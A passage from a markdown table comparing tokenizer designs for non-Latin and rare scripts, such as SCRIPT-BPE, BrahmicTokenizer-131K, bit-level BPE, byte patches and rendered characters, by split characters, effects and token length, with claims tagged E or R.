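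| SCRIPT-BPE | no tokens that mix whole and partial characters (E), benefit to a model likely (R) | possibly stronger, through shared block tokens (R) | two tokens per character at most (R), no average saving over bytes with the same splitting rule (E) |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | fewer split characters in Odia (E), more in removed scripts (R) | no clear change (R) | large savings in Odia (E), longer text in removed scripts (R) |
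| Bit-level BPE | fewer undecodable outputs from small models (E) | no change (R) | savings of 0.8% to 3.1% (E) |
| Byte models with patches | better on altered text and some rare scripts (E) | probably remains (R) | patches as long as tokens on average (E), perhaps shorter in rare scripts (R) |
| Rendered characters | fewer errors in English speech with homoglyphs (E) | disappears if the shapes are identical (R) | equal for all scripts at one position per character (R) |
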